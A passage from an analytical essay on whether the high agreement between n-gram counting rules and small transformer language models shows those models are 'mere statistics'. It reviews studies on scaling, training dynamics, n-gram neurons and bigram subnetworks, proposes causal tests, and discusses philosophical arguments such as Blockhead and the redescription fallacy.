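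Longer training has a similar result. The TinyStories model behind the headline figure also has 160 million parameters, but it made four passes through the data and has an accuracy of 69.6%. That is 6.4 points higher than after one pass, while agreement differs by less than a point on either measure. This gain in accuracy is larger than any in the table, though the two accuracies may not have been measured on the same test stories.

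The search may help keep agreement steady, because when a better model makes a different prediction, the search can pick a different rule to match it. Testing a rule fixed in advance, such as backoff, would avoid this problem, but Nguyen doesn't report backoff's agreement by model size. The results for one token of context come close to such a test, because the search then has only two rules to choose from and does no better than backoff in the main experiments. This table shows the change in agreement from the smallest to the largest model, in percentage points, with agreement measured by variational distance.

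| Tokens of context | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | −0.9 | −1.2 | −1.4 | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Wikipedia | −1.6 | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.8 | +0.9 | +1.2 |

Larger models agree less with the short rules, and on Wikipedia they agree more with the long ones. The changes are small, and with only about 20,000 test tokens per dataset, a difference of a few tenths of a point means little.

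The distances give mixed results too. From the smallest to the largest model, the mean L-infinity distance grows from 0.141 to 0.157 on TinyStories and from 0.135 to 0.150 on Wikipedia, while the variational distance stays level or falls slightly. Part of the growth may come from the larger models being more confident. On Wikipedia, the average probability they assign to the actual next token rises from 0.38 to 0.44, and L-infinity distance penalizes disagreement least when a model spreads its probability over many tokens.

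### From short rules to long ones during training

Nguyen also measured the distance between a TinyStories model and its closest rules throughout training. At the start, the model gives every token about the same probability. Its predictions then move closer to rules of every length. Later, they move away from rules with up to four tokens of context while still getting closer to rules with six or seven. Nguyen calls this a kind of curriculum learning because the model learns simple patterns before more complex ones, even though the training text comes in random order.

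As a model improves during training, its predictions therefore get closer to a short rule at first and later move away from it.

A deliberately limited model can fit a rule better than an ordinary one. Nguyen trained a model that could use only one token of context, then had it and an ordinary model each predict what follows a single token. The limited model's predictions were much closer to the bigram counts because it could not learn anything else.

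But moving away from short patterns isn't always progress. In an overfitting experiment, Nguyen trained the 1.4-billion-parameter model on TinyStories for ten passes. It kept improving on the training stories but eventually got worse on new ones. When it was given only the last two to seven tokens, it eventually got worse on both. Nguyen attributes this to the model using its capacity to memorise long contexts, leaving less for learning what usually follows shorter ones. Nguyen didn't measure agreement with n-gram rules here, but such a model could well agree with them less because it had become worse at predicting new text.

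### What "up to 98%" of the variance refers to

Michaelov and colleagues found a similar shift towards longer n-grams in all the models they studied. They also found that three simple quantities explain up to 98% of the variance, but this figure measures something different from the 79% agreement and comes from early in training.

They took one word from each of about 78,000 web sentences and recorded the logarithm of the probability that a model gave it. They then fitted a formula to these values:

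log-probability = a + b × log frequency + c × 5-gram log-probability + d × similarity in meaning to the context

The weights a, b, c and d are the same for every word but differ between training stages. Unlike Nguyen's search, this method can't choose a different rule for each prediction after seeing it. The formula also fitted about 39,000 other words almost equally well, so the result doesn't come from overfitting.

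The share of variance explained is

1 − (average squared error of the formula) / (variance of the model's log-probabilities)

It peaked at 86% to 98%, depending on the model, very early in training, when word frequency had its strongest effect. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) discusses the timing in Pythia, a family of ten transformers trained on 300 billion tokens. The models' predictions were most like two- and three-word counts after about 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through training, and matched word frequency best even earlier.

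After the peak, the fit fell sharply. It fell most in the largest Pythia models, which began to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks during the same phase. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the large models' predictions had begun to reflect more complex cues. The three quantities still explained at least half of the variance in fully trained models, but the figure of "up to 98%" applies only to models very early in training.

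This is better evidence than Nguyen's size comparison that capability is linked to moving away from n-grams, because it covers many more models and uses a fixed formula. It is still only a correlation, since much else changes during training. Michaelov and colleagues also cite evidence that larger models still favour common word sequences, sometimes even where these are wrong.

Explained variance also can't be compared directly with top-1 agreement. It concerns the probability of the word that appears in the sentence, whether or not that word is the model's top choice. It can also be high when the formula makes fairly large errors, because word probabilities vary widely. Suppose the log-probabilities, in bits, have a standard deviation of 4, and the formula is typically wrong by 1 bit, a factor of two in probability. The formula then explains 1 − 1²/4², or about 94%, of the variance, but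 an error that size is easily enough to swap a model's first and second choices.

The reverse can happen too. Agreement could be 100% while explained variance was low, because agreement ignores every word below first place.

### Weaker correlation with 5-grams in larger models

*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compares Pythia models with both n-gram counts and people. It uses 3,085 unfinished sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", each with at least 100 human answers for the next word.

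The researchers ranked possible next words by the model's probability and by a 5-gram score from Wikipedia. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter model and 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The larger models' rankings generally matched people's answers better. The 5-gram scores had a correlation of only 0.18 with people's answers, so a model that matched the scores perfectly would predict those answers poorly.

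The bee sentence shows why a top-1 score can miss this improvement. The models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters both rank "swarm" first and "bee" second. The smaller model's third choice is "new", which often follows "a" but doesn't complete the sentence. The larger model's third choice, "h", is more sensible because it may be the start of "hive", which was people's most common answer.

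These results don't contradict Nguyen's flat agreement figures. A 5-gram score is a single rule fixed in advance, and a rank correlation includes words ranked below first. The largest model here is also 40 times the size of the smallest, compared with about nine times in Nguyen's experiment. Any of these differences could reveal a change that Nguyen's search misses. The sentences are short and specially written, and the counts come from Wikipedia instead of the models' training data, so the decline might be different on ordinary text.

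### N-gram statistics and human reading

People tend to read predictable words faster, so researchers use language models to predict reading times. Michaelov and Levy compared three families of models with eye-tracking data from people reading short passages and a novel. The more closely a model's predictions followed n-gram counts, the better they matched reading times. For counts of two-word sequences, this correlation ranged from 0.88 to 0.99, depending on the models and the measure of reading time.

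The Pythia models matched reading times best around the point when they were most like n-grams, and the match got worse as they kept improving at predicting text. Michaelov and Levy propose that the eyes usually move on before the brain has fully combined a word with what came before. Expectations during reading may therefore depend partly on quick associations with the last word or two.

They don't conclude that n-grams fully explain reading, and they note that more powerful models better predict some other measures of language processing. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) also finds that better word prediction eventually makes a model less like people. But it considers n-gram models too limited to represent human prediction, because people use much longer contexts, and suggests that language models' far greater memory may be one reason for the mismatch.

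The people who produced these reading times can also answer questions about a novel that no bigram model could answer, so resembling n-gram statistics on one measure does not show a lack of understanding. A language model's top choices are likewise only one measure of its behaviour, and a model can closely match n-grams there while having abilities that show up on other measures.

### People are worse than small models at guessing the next token

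Top-1 accuracy is also a poor measure of competence when we compare people with models. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token in web text and showed them the correct answer after each guess. The participants made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and a model with only 125 million parameters did better than every participant.

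Practice didn't help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%. Unfamiliar tokens may explain some of the gap, which shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. In a second experiment, people judged which of two tokens was more likely and by how much. They again did worse than a small model, although some found the scoring system confusing.

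Shlegeris and colleagues explain that predicting text and writing it are different tasks. A writer needs one good continuation, while a predictor has to estimate how likely every continuation is, which includes predicting facts and habits of style that have little to do with whether the text makes sense. People write more coherently than GPT-2, even though GPT-2 predicts tokens better than they do.

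The 5-gram model that Liu and colleagues tested on human-written documents also had an accuracy of 29%. The texts were different, so the exact match is a coincidence, but similar accuracy doesn't mean that people and 5-gram models are about equally competent at language.

Agreement has the same problem, since a counting rule could agree with a model more often than a person does just because the person is worse at guessing tokens. People's accuracy differs from GPT-3's by 27 points, so they can agree with it on at most 73% of tokens.

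Even when accuracy rises with model size, memorisation may be part of the reason. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) finds that larger models are better at predicting the next word in well-known texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*, and that the relationship is strong enough to help estimate a model's size. A model that has memorised a passage can predict the next word in it without being any better at understanding a new passage.

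### Similar behaviour without the same ability

A model can also respond to changes in training much as a larger model does, even when it can't do the task. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of different sizes on each of ten datasets, then checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss on a test also gave a 760-million-parameter model a low loss.

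The losses were usually highly correlated, even for a model with 57 million parameters that used 175 times less computing power in training than the large model. On two tests, HellaSwag and COPA, the losses were highly correlated even for small models whose accuracy was no better than guessing. The large model always did significantly better than guessing.

Loss can reflect changes that accuracy does not. Suppose better training data raises the probability a small model gives to the right answer from 0.10 to 0.15, while a wrong answer stays at 0.30. The loss improves, but accuracy stays the same because the model still chooses the wrong answer. In a larger model, the same data might raise the probability of the right answer from 0.25 to 0.40 and make it the model's top choice.

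These correlations compare losses across training datasets, not individual predictions. They also depend on the test, and the smallest model, with 40 million parameters, matched the large one less well on the question-answering tests SQuAD and TriviaQA. Still, they show that a system can closely track a more capable one without sharing its ability. High agreement between n-gram rules and a model therefore doesn't show that the rules have the model's abilities, or that the model is as limited as the rules.

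### How far these models are from current ones

The models in these comparisons are small by current standards. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, 125 times as many as Nguyen's largest model and about 15 times as many as the largest Pythia model. Developers often don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so we can't calculate exactly how much larger today's models are.

The training also differs. Nguyen's datasets contain at most a few billion tokens, while Michaelov and Levy counted n-grams in public training datasets containing up to trillions of tokens. Nguyen's models and Pythia were also trained only to predict text. Current models usually get further training to follow instructions and solve problems, often with reinforcement learning. Jacobs and Grobol warn that their findings may not apply to models trained that way.

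Some recent designs include n-gram information directly. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) tests a model that learns a separate representation for each of many short token sequences. As the number of sequences increased from about 5 million to 50 million, scores on Chinese-language benchmarks rose consistently. The extra sequences also added parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of n-gram information. Still, it suggests that a model can become more capable while making more use of n-grams.

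People also use current models to write programs, solve mathematical problems and carry out long tasks, not just to continue children's stories or encyclopedia articles. Nguyen describes the paper's experiments as "far removed" from the scale of models in practical use.

We therefore can't assume that agreement would stay at 79% or 68% in a current model. Larger training datasets would give the rules more matches, which might raise agreement, but better use of long contexts might lower it. The Pythia models and n-gram counts for their training data are public, so researchers could at least extend the comparison to 12 billion parameters. They could measure how often backoff agrees with each Pythia model on the same new text, separately for easy and hard tokens, to see whether a fixed rule describes the models less well as they improve.

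## Testing whether the model computes the rule it agrees with

A rule and a model can choose the same token for different reasons. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, discuss a sentence that begins "In the year Scarlett Johansson was born" and breaks off after "the Summer Olympics were hosted in the country of". The right continuation is "United States", and a model could get there in at least three ways:

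- "United States" may often follow "the country of" in the training data. An n-gram rule could make the prediction from those three words alone.
- Johansson's name may often appear near "United States" in the training data, so that the name is enough to make the answer likely.
- The model may retrieve the year of her birth, 1984, and then the country that hosted the Games that year.

The output is the same in each case, so it can't show which process produced it. Changing the name to that of someone born in 1992, when Spain hosted the Games, can distinguish the two processes. The n-gram rule would still predict "United States", while the two-step inference would give "Spain".

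### Simplified models that fail on new structures

Researchers often study a neural network by simplifying part of it and examining the result. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the simplified version still behaves like the original on new kinds of input.

They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. After "( [ ]", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ")". The language had 20 types of bracket, and the 200,000 training sequences had up to ten levels of nesting.

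A sequence's structure is its order of opening and closing brackets, regardless of type. So "( [ ] )" and "{ ( ) }" have the same structure, but "( ) [ ]" has a different one. Some test sequences had structures from the training set with different bracket types, some had new structures, and some had deeper nesting than the training set. The score counted only closing brackets at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets. The original models were perfect on familiar structures, almost perfect on new ones, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

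Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second of the model's two attention layers, which finds the matching opening bracket. This layer computes two lists of 32 numbers for each token, a query and a key, and gives more weight to earlier tokens whose keys fit the current token's query. The researchers collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences and kept only the directions in which these varied most.

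With only four dimensions left, the simplified models matched the originals' predictions almost 100% of the time on familiar structures. On new structures, their predictions differed considerably, although the originals still got nearly everything right. Testing only familiar structures would have suggested that four dimensions were enough to explain the model.

The simplified keys and queries mainly captured coarse patterns, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth. These may be enough to find a bracket's partner in a familiar sequence, but the original keys and queries used finer information about depth to handle new sequences.

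A simplified model can also be more accurate than the original. Friedman and colleagues simplified models by putting all the attention weight on the single best-fitting token. The simplified models closely matched the originals except on deeper nesting, where the simplified ones were slightly more accurate.

The researchers also trained larger models to predict the next character of computer code. They trained them on Java functions, and the tests also included functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. This time they simplified the attention heads (parallel attention units within a layer) one at a time, and counted how often the prediction changed on characters that the original model got right. It changed more often in the unfamiliar languages than in Java.

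The gap was largest for words that had already occurred in the function. Simplifying one head left 75% of these predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. This head appeared to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps copy what came next. The gap was smaller for spaces and for Java's reserved words, perhaps because these depend more on nearby text. More deeply nested Java functions showed no clear gap, so a simplified model doesn't always fail when the input changes.

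### How far the lesson applies to counting rules

Researchers increasingly build simpler stand-ins, or proxies, that reproduce a neural network's internal activity. Two networks can produce the same output with different algorithms, so a proxy may contain mechanisms that the original lacks, or lack some that it has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, calls this the proxy fidelity problem. If researchers find no mechanism for deception in the proxy, for example, they can't conclude that the original has none.

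The concern is greater for Nguyen's rules, which come from counts of the training text and use nothing from inside the model. The simplified bracket models kept all of the original except some of the information in one attention layer, and they still behaved differently from it. We have less reason to expect a rule that shares no parts with the model to behave like it on new kinds of text.

However, Nguyen tested the rules on stories and articles outside the training data, where many contexts were new. In the bracket experiment, almost every new sequence from the same source as the training data had a new structure, and the simplified models did about as badly on these as on the long sequences with new structures. If the n-gram rules fail in a similar way on new children's stories, the 21 or 22% disagreement on TinyStories already includes some of those failures. The figure doesn't show how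 well the rules would match the model on other kinds of text.

Another difference is that Friedman and colleagues applied each simplified model unchanged to every test sequence, so its predictions could turn out wrong. The search for the optimal rule picks a new rule for every token, which can hide the same kind of failure.

### N-gram detectors and bigram subnetworks

There is good evidence that transformers contain parts that work with n-grams. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, examined the OPT models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters. A neuron here is a unit in a feedforward layer, which processes each position separately. In these models a neuron is either active or exactly zero, so the researchers could record which tokens activated it.

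A neuron counted as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it was active at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens occurred. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". When the "weather" neuron is active, it makes "patterns" and "conditions" more likely as the next token, much as a bigram rule would. It also makes "weather" less likely, and more than 80% of the detectors similarly lower the probability of the tokens that activate them.

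Voita and colleagues also found neurons that detect three-token sequences, using the same 95% thresholds but allowing up to 50 sequences per neuron. Larger models generally had more of these neurons, and the number of sequences the neurons covered jumped at 30 billion parameters. So models can develop more n-gram detectors as they grow, even as they learn other things. The study recorded when neurons were active but didn't switch any off, so it doesn't measure how much the models' predictions depend on them.

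Chang and Bergen (2025) removed parts of models in *Bigram Subnetworks*. They always kept a few kinds of parameters, such as the embeddings (the numbers that represent each token at the input and output). Among the rest, they first ran an automatic search for a small set that would predict like a bigram model when all the others were set to zero. The search compared each set's predictions with bigram probabilities and penalised sets with too many parameters.

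The table gives the size of some of these subnetworks as a share of all non-embedding parameters. The correlations are between the log-probability of each actual next token and its log-probability under a bigram model.

| Model | Parameters in subnetwork | Share of model | Subnetwork's correlation with bigrams | Full model's correlation with bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.9 million | 1.1% | 0.952 | 0.624 |
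| GPT-2 large | 0.7 million | 0.10% | 0.946 | 0.583 |
| Pythia 160M | 7.2 million | 8.5% | 0.953 | 0.690 |
| Pythia 1B | 1.4 million | 0.17% | 0.959 | 0.632 |

When Chang and Bergen removed these parameters, the models became much worse at predicting text. Given "This is a sentence that", GPT-2 large produced only line breaks. Removing a random set of the same size, spread over the same parts of the network, had almost no effect, and the model still wrote fluent sentences.

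The removal result is stronger evidence than the existence of the subnetworks, because a search can find a bigram predictor in a network that never learned one. When the researchers randomized all of Pythia 1B's parameters except its trained embeddings, the search still found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.986, compared with 0.987 in the fully trained model under the same search settings. Much of the bigram information must therefore be available from the embeddings, and the search can pick out parameters that happen to extract it.

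Removing these parameters shows that the trained model needs them, but they may also serve other functions. Chang and Bergen don't claim that the full model first makes a bigram prediction and then revises it. The subnetworks remained long after the full models had moved away from bigram predictions during training, so a model can contain an n-gram subnetwork without predicting like an n-gram model. When a rule and a model agree on a particular token, we still don't know whether such a subnetwork caused the agreement.

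### Rules extracted from attention weights

Researchers can also derive rules from the model itself. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) did this for the attention heads of GPT-2 small in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They used another neural network to break the activity going into and out of each head into features, which are patterns that are active in some contexts and zero in others. They then used the head's weights to work out which pairs of input features would activate each output feature.

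The simplest result is a skip-gram rule, which requires one thing earlier in the text and another at the current position, with any number of tokens in between. For example, one feature is active at "then" if "If" came earlier. Nguyen's wildcards can't express this rule in general, because each wildcard stands for exactly one token and the context is limited to seven tokens.

About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, though later layers needed more rules and had a worse fit. The test was fairly easy, since the rules only had to separate the contexts that activated a feature most strongly from random contexts where its activation was zero. The rules also predict the activity of an internal feature, and many features contribute to each next-token prediction. A good fit therefore doesn't mean that 100 rules can replace GPT-2 small.

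Other rules suppress a feature. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://", but the word "twitter" earlier in the text draws attention away from "://" and weakens the feature. The paper's estimates of how many features have suppressing rules range from over a quarter to a majority. When Friedman and colleagues added a suppressing word to the start of texts that would normally activate first-layer features, the features became weaker on average, and each extra copy of the word weakened them further.

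Such rules are easy to miss in ordinary text because the suppressing word is usually absent. It occurred in only about 5 to 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule. A rule that omits this word could therefore agree with the model most of the time and still incompletely describe what the model computes.

### Changing a token that the rule ignores

Three kinds of experiment would test whether an n-gram rule describes the model's computation, and Nguyen's main experiments include none of them. The easiest is to change a part of the context that the rule doesn't use.

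One rule agrees with the model in predicting "play" after "Roxy loved to". The rule depends only on a full stop followed by any one token and "loved to", so its prediction stays the same if we change Roxy from a rhinoceros to a fish. The model's prediction should also stay the same if the model computes this rule, but it might give more probability to "swim" if it uses the kind of animal.

Almost any edit will move a model's probabilities a little, so the experiment also needs an edit that should matter. We could replace "loved" with "forgot" and look up what follows the new pattern in the training data. If the model computes the rule, changing the animal should hardly move its distribution, and changing the verb should move it towards the new counts.

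A model could pass for other reasons, for example if it has learned that characters in children's stories usually like to play. A clear failure would be more informative, since it would show that the prediction depends on something the rule leaves out.

### Using sequences that are absent from training

Another test uses contexts for which the training data contain no useful n-gram. Almost every long context is new as a whole, but a rule can still get the right answer from a short pattern within it, so the test has to exclude such patterns.

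Yang and colleagues did something similar with questions that require two facts, such as a person's year of birth and the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature that year. They kept a question only if the person and the answer never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents, which stood in for training data that companies don't publish. They also excluded questions that a model could answer by guessing without the person's name. By their analysis, 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset allowed shortcuts.

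They then tested 41 models on questions for which the model knew both separate facts. The models had to answer without writing out the intermediate step. The best models of 2024 were right about 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. The country result is based on only 166 of the dataset's 7,232 questions, while 6,975 involve a year.

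These results suggest that the models could combine two facts internally for some questions but rarely for others. A finding about how a model predicts one kind of token may therefore not apply to another. The intermediate step in the Olympics sentence is a year, so a correct answer would be weak evidence of two-step inference unless tests had ruled out the shortcuts.

To test the n-gram rules, we could write short stories in which the rules all predict one token but the story's meaning implies another. For example, a story could describe a character who hates playing and loves only to count, then end with "loved to". If the model predicts "play", that would support the rules. If it predicts "count", the rules don't explain this prediction, although the model might still use them in ordinary stories.

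### Removing the supporting text and retraining

The most direct test of whether the model learned a rule from particular passages is to retrain it without them. In Roxy's story, the closest suffix rule after "trees, rocks," has 148 matches in the training data, and its top prediction is "and". Suppose "and" follows 120 of them. If we delete the stories containing those 120 passages, the rule has 28 matches left and no longer predicts "and".

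After retraining, a model that depends on this rule should also become less likely to predict "and" here. The data would still contain thousands of other lists, so a model that has learned that "and" often comes before the last item in a list should hardly change. We would need to train models with the same number of randomly chosen stories removed for comparison, and train each version several times to allow for differences between runs.

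This would be practical for a model as small as the TinyStories one, but it would be harder for rules with many matches. The rule for "Roxy loved to" has 279,605 matches, and deleting the stories that contain them would change much more than one rule.

If the prediction changes, the deleted text mattered, but the model may have learned something broader from it than a count. If the prediction stays the same, the model can make it without those passages, though it could still be using a similar n-gram rule supported by other examples. The experiment should also check whether any closely related rule still predicts the same token.

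### Why the rule has to stay fixed

In all three experiments, the researcher has to write down the rule before seeing how the model responds. Suppose Roxy becomes a fish and the model's top choice changes from "play" to "swim". The original rule still predicts "play", so it has failed. But a new search through up to 610 rules might find one whose top choice is "swim", perhaps based on a single match in the training data. If we counted that as agreement, the n-gram account would fit almost any result, because we could choose a new rule each time the model's behaviour changed.

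The rule can depend on the context, as long as the method of choosing it doesn't use the model's new output. For example, backoff may switch to a shorter run of tokens after an edit, and its prediction can still be wrong. The earlier controls for choosing among rules would provide other such methods.

The researcher also has to decide beforehand how large a change in the model's distribution counts as a failure. Otherwise it would be easy to dismiss an inconvenient change as noise.

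### Testing the steps inside the network

A fixed rule that passes all these tests might still produce the same outputs as the model by a different process. Barez and colleagues suggest testing a proxy's internal steps with interchange interventions. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as it should under the proposed mechanism.

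To test the "loved to" rule, a researcher could look for the part of the network that represents the last two words and replace its state with the one it has for "forgot to". If the model computes this rule, its prediction should change to what usually follows "forgot to", even though the text is still "loved to". Nguyen's rules don't specify where in the network that part is, so the researcher would first have to find a plausible location.

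Even if the test succeeds, there could be more than one way to describe the mechanism. Barez and colleagues note that several explanations can fit the same causal evidence, partly because researchers choose the level of detail. For example, the same internal state might represent the exact words "loved to" or the broader idea that a character enjoys something. One could distinguish these by copying in the state from "enjoyed" or "was fond of" and checking whether the prediction stays much the same.

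## Judging the step from agreement to mere statistics

Calling a language model "mere statistics" can be a claim about how it learned, what it outputs, how it works inside or what it can do. The agreement figures are much stronger evidence about some of these claims than about others.

| Claim | What would test it | What 79% and 68% add |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned from the statistics of text | Knowing how developers trained it | Almost nothing |
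| Its outputs are functions of short n-gram counts | Comparing its predictions with a rule fixed in advance | Direct but partial evidence |
| Its workings are surface association only | Experiments on edited texts and on the network's internals | Weak evidence |
| It lacks competence | New cases where short counts give the wrong answer | Very little |

Nguyen's models learned from the statistics of text. Training starts with random parameters and repeatedly adjusts them to give more probability to the token that comes next. The models would have learned this way even if the agreement were 5%. Knowing that a model was trained this way also tells us little about what it learned. For example, people who can add write mostly correct sums, so a model can predict their text better by learning addition.

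Nguyen's experiments address the claim about outputs. A single pair of stories could refute the exact form of this claim. If a prediction depends only on counts for the last seven tokens, it must be the same in any two contexts that end in the same seven tokens. The story about Roxy and a story about a dog called Rover could both contain "and hills. One day, R". A model that completed both names correctly must be using more than those seven tokens. The TinyStories model gets Roxy's name right, and it could very likely do the same for Rover.

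A looser version of the claim is that counts of short n-grams approximate the model's outputs. Backoff's lower agreement figures, about 57% and 44%, are a fairer test of this than the 79% and 68%, which come from choosing the rule after seeing the model's prediction. The higher figures show that some short n-gram rule often predicts the model's top choice, but not that the counts determine it.

Agreement is weaker evidence about how the model works, because it supports surface association only if other kinds of model would be less likely to produce it. Suppose high agreement has a 95% probability if the model works by surface association alone and a 90% probability if it does more. Someone who gave surface association alone a 50% chance should then raise that only to about 51%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but running the same search on human writing would help estimate them, since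 people might match the rules nearly as often.

### The case for deflation

Prominent sceptics about language models do not use agreement figures. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, calls these models "n-gram models on steroids". A footnote uses "n-gram" for a model that predicts the n-th token from the n − 1 tokens before it, not for one based on short counts. Kambhampati therefore describes GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, as roughly a 3001-gram model.

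By the same convention, Nguyen's longest rules are 8-grams. A model with a 3,000-token context differs from these rules in more than context length. It can't get its predictions by counting what followed the whole context, because a vocabulary like Nguyen's allows about 10^13,500 different contexts of that length, and almost none of them occur in any training set.

Kambhampati calls what a language model does approximate retrieval. The model reconstructs a likely completion word by word, mixing pieces of what it has learned, whereas a database returns exactly what someone stored in it. On this account, both creativity and made-up facts come from the model not reliably storing complete answers.

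Kambhampati's evidence comes from planning tasks such as Blocks World, in which a planner must find a sequence of moves to rearrange stacks of blocks. GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 30% of the problems, more than earlier models. To find out whether the improvement came from planning or from better retrieval, Kambhampati's group disguised the names of the actions and objects. This left the logic of each problem unchanged but removed the familiar wording. GPT-4's performance dropped steeply, while standard planning programs had no difficulty.

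Changing a problem's wording while keeping the problem the same tests competence better than an agreement figure does. GPT-4's results on these tests show that it relied heavily on familiar words, but it may still have done some planning, since people can also find a logic puzzle harder when its words are meaningless. The tests used models from 2023 and earlier, so the scores are poor evidence about current ones.

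Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues made a different argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They describe a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. They argue that the training text contains the words people wrote but not what they meant by them, so readers supply the meaning when they find the output sensible. The paper appeared three years before Nguyen's, and its argument does not depend on how often n-gram rules agree with models.

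These sceptics' arguments therefore don't depend on the agreement figures. Anyone who cites the 79% figure in support of those arguments needs to explain how a result about counts of short word sequences bears on planning or meaning.

### Whether the ability is in choosing the rule

One reply to the deflationary reading is that the rules leave out the difficult part. In chess, a list of legal moves always includes the move a grandmaster plays. A search that picked out that move from the list after each turn would match the grandmaster's play 100% of the time, but it would have none of the grandmaster's skill in choosing moves.

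Nguyen's rules are more informative than a list of legal moves, because many of them often share a top choice. After "Once upon", almost any rule that uses both words will predict "a", leaving little to choose. The reply is stronger where the rules' top choices differ and the model's choice is right. A model that responds to the useful part of the context in those places is doing something the counts alone do not.

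A deflationist can answer that choosing the rule may be simple too, since van den Bosch's gate for n-gram drafters used only a few clues to better predict when an n-gram would match the model. If similar clues could choose among Nguyen's rules almost as well as the search does, the choice would leave little room for a hidden ability. The case for such an ability would be much stronger if simple selectors kept failing on tokens that the model predicts correctly. Nobody has tested this with Nguyen's rules, so for now the choice is only a possible place for the ability.

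### When a simpler description rules out an ability

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) describe the redescription fallacy, which critics commit when they argue that a system lacks some cognitive capacity just because its operations can also be described in simpler terms, such as linear algebra or next-token prediction. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is just hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think because it is just neurons firing.

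The inference also needs evidence that the kind of system described lacks the capacity in question. A deflationist can often provide this evidence for short n-gram rules. For example, a rule that uses only the last seven tokens can't reliably choose the closing bracket to match one opened ten tokens earlier, however good its counts are. If a model always behaved like such a rule, the deflationist could validly conclude that it lacks this ability too.

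But Nguyen's models don't always behave like such a rule. Kambhampati's 3001-gram description does fit a language model, but it rules out very little. It would also fit a planning program that read a problem of up to 3,000 tokens and printed a correct solution one token at a time. Because "n-gram model" covers both the rule and Kambhampati's description, readers can miss that only the rule would limit the model, and that the model doesn't always follow it.

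This objection doesn't apply to the test with disguised names, which measures what GPT-4 can do. But Kambhampati also writes that nothing in the training and use of language models suggests that they can do principled reasoning. Millière and Buckner reply to arguments of this kind that a model's design, training goal and data are often not enough to determine what it can do. Much depends on what the model acquired during training, which researchers have to find out by experiment.

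In the SCAN test, a network must turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The test commands combine familiar parts in ways that do not occur in the training set. Early neural networks did poorly, but many transformers have since achieved good or even perfect scores, some with modified designs and others with additional training examples. This is evidence against the view that such networks cannot in principle recombine what they have learned. A deflationist can fairly reply that researchers adapted these networks to an artificial task, so the scores don't show that a particular language model has the same ability.

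### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose conversation is indistinguishable from an adult's. A large team has worked out in advance a good reply to anything a questioner might say, and the machine looks it up. According to Millière and Buckner, philosophers generally agree that this machine, now often called Blockhead, would not be intelligent. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

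People usually use the Blockhead argument against claims that a fluent model must understand what it writes. But it also counts against concluding that a model is merely doing statistics because its predictions agree with n-gram rules. Suppose Blockhead, which is a lookup table, gives exactly the replies that a particular woman would give. They agree 100% of the time, although she is intelligent and the machine is not. If perfect agreement with a lookup table doesn't show that she lacks understanding, 79% agreement with counting rules can't show that a language model lacks it.

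A deflationist can accept this and argue that the burden of proof is on anyone who says a model does more than retrieve. Millière and Buckner themselves suggest treating Blockhead as the null hypothesis, the assumption that evidence has to overturn. Psychologists who study animals have long taken a similar approach, considering reflexes and simple conditioning before more demanding explanations. Retrieval is also a realistic possibility, since large neural networks can memorise the labels of millions of examples even when those labels are random.

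A literal lookup table is unrealistic, however. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would be 10^100 texts of 100 tokens, far too many for any machine to store. A model that continues new texts sensibly must combine or generalise from what it has stored.

Kambhampati's approximate retrieval already allows for this, because it mixes and matches pieces instead of finding whole answers. Millière and Buckner similarly describe models as systems that can blend patterns from their training data flexibly enough to produce new text. They add that many empiricist philosophers have thought flexible copying of abstract patterns could be a basis for intelligence and rational decisions. The two sides partly agree about what models do, but disagree about whether it can amount to reasoning. A different agreement figure wouldn't resolve this, since it measures how well n-gram rules match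 the models' outputs, and both sides already accept that models go beyond exact matches.

### Nguyen's own interpretation

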